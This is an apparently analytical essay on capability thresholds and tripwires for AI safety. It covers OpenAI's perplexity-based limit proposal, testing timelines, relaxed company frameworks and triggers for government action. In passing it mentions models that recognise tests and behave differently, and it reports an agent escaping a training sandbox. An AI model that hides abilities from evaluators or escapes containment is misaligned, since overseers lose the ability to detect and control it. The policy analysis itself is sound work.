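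On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed adjustable limits on superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

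OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability p to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next, and

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. If it improved to one in four, its perplexity would fall to 4. Developers can measure perplexity before they train a model to follow instructions or use tools, so a perplexity limit could give them an early warning.

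But most of what makes a model dangerous may come from that later training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores on OpenAI's published graph, although nearly three years separated them. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score could have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Scores also depend on the test text and on how a model divides words into pieces, so it is hard to compare models from different companies. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful because the graph shows a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI proposes to use it alongside other tests.

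The proposal leaves out most of what would make it enforceable. It sets no initial limit and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman called it a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

The proposal also reflects a change in emphasis. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes an earlier text in which Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever warned against applying standards like those for superintelligence to technology "far below this bar". In 2026 OpenAI slowed its work because of the hacking ability of a model that was far from superintelligence. The company now treats a particular ability as a trigger for safeguards and wants general ability to be another.

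### Where the positions overlap

MIRI wants an international halt, Hendrycks and colleagues want limits on access, and Kapoor and colleagues favour resilience. No single threshold could work for such different measures.

The positions come closest to agreement on automated AI research. MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues fear it, and even Kapoor and colleagues want to measure progress towards it. OpenAI opposes fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. People can therefore support safeguards triggered by automated AI research without first agreeing on whether AGI exists or matters.

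A trigger based on a model's ability to improve itself would be less useful against misuse, because a model can help an attacker without that ability. Outsiders also depend on companies for the evidence, as METR did at Anthropic.

### When tests miss an ability or come too late

A capability threshold works only if the tests find the ability. A model may do badly because the testers gave it poor tools, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate, or it may recognise the test and behave differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by applying safeguards when they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Safeguards then depend on whether the ability can be ruled out, not on whether it has been proven, which leads to some false alarms. This approach doesn't help with an ability that nobody thought to test for.

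Even a perfect test can come too late. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to put a new safeguard in place. In the worst case, a model passes the threshold just after a test, and nine months go by before the safeguard works. If AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found in November 2026, it grows in that time by a factor of

2^(9/3.6) ≈ 5.7.

If a horizon of 100 hours were dangerous, the threshold would have to be about 18 hours. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the factor would be only 2.4, so the threshold could be about 41 hours. Thresholds therefore need a wider margin as progress speeds up, unless companies test more often or prepare the safeguards in advance.

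Thresholds may also be set at the wrong level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High threshold for hacking because it refers to automating attacks, when AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can automate anything. The paper also describes the Critical threshold as extremely high. The Hugging Face breach gives this criticism some support, since the models responsible had not been designated Critical.

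### When companies move the line

A company that sets its own thresholds can change them when they become inconvenient. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the version of its framework introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that many of the dangers of persuasion call for a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI.

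The same update allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. In February 2026, Anthropic similarly gave up a promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The companies have an argument for this flexibility, since a careful company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without removing the danger. But if every company may relax its rules when another does, the least careful one effectively sets the standard for all of them.

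Revisions can also make rules stricter. OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach extended safeguards to more models and more kinds of work. A ban on revisions would have prevented that. It would be better to let companies tighten a threshold at any time but require outside approval to loosen one, particularly after a model has come close to it. Altman and Brockman's call for shared standards partly addresses the competitive problem, but only weakly until somebody has the power to enforce them.

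### Specialised systems

A limit on general ability can fail to cover specialised systems. Neither a ban on superintelligence nor a perplexity limit for language models would cover a biological design tool such as Evo. MIRI's compute limit would cover a specialised model if its training used enough compute, but a small model could stay well below the limit.

Supporters of a ban can reply that it is meant to prevent loss of control and that other rules can deal with misuse. This is reasonable because the two dangers call for different safeguards. For example, screening DNA orders makes it harder to misuse a design tool but would do little to contain a superintelligence. However, supporters who make this reply must accept that one limit on general ability would not be enough.

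Capability thresholds have the opposite weakness. A company's models could pass every test for hacking and biology while AI gradually took over most of the work and decisions that give people influence. No single model would have exceeded a threshold, so a regulator who looked only at models would find no reason to act.

### Whether tripwires lead to action

Sarma and colleagues doubt that thresholds should trigger automatic policy responses from governments. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to set beforehand, people disagree about what it means when AI reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody could have predicted.

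They still want governments to choose explicit triggers for reconsidering plans, rather than for taking a fixed action. If AI could complete several-week software projects by itself, or automate more than half of AI research, officials would have to revise any plan that assumed a long wait.

Astra is a partial counterexample. OpenAI extended its monitoring soon after concluding that the model might be Critical. Unlike governments when a chatbot passed a bar exam, the company had chosen the threshold to trigger safeguards, had written down what the threshold required, and could act without anyone's permission.

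But OpenAI's most drastic steps followed accidents. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and Constantin reports that it paused its most capable models again in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Accidents may lead to action because they are easy to observe and hard to dispute. But safeguards triggered by an accident come too late for its first victim, and MIRI's concern is that humanity might not survive the first serious accident.

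A tripwire is more likely to work if doing nothing leads to a pause. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff can continue an activity after an alarm only if they show that the alarm is false. A government could apply the same principle to training runs by requiring a company that crosses a threshold to stop until an outside evaluator approves its safeguards. The law would have to name the evaluator beforehand and guarantee it access to the model, since a company under pressure to resume would have little reason to agree to either afterwards.
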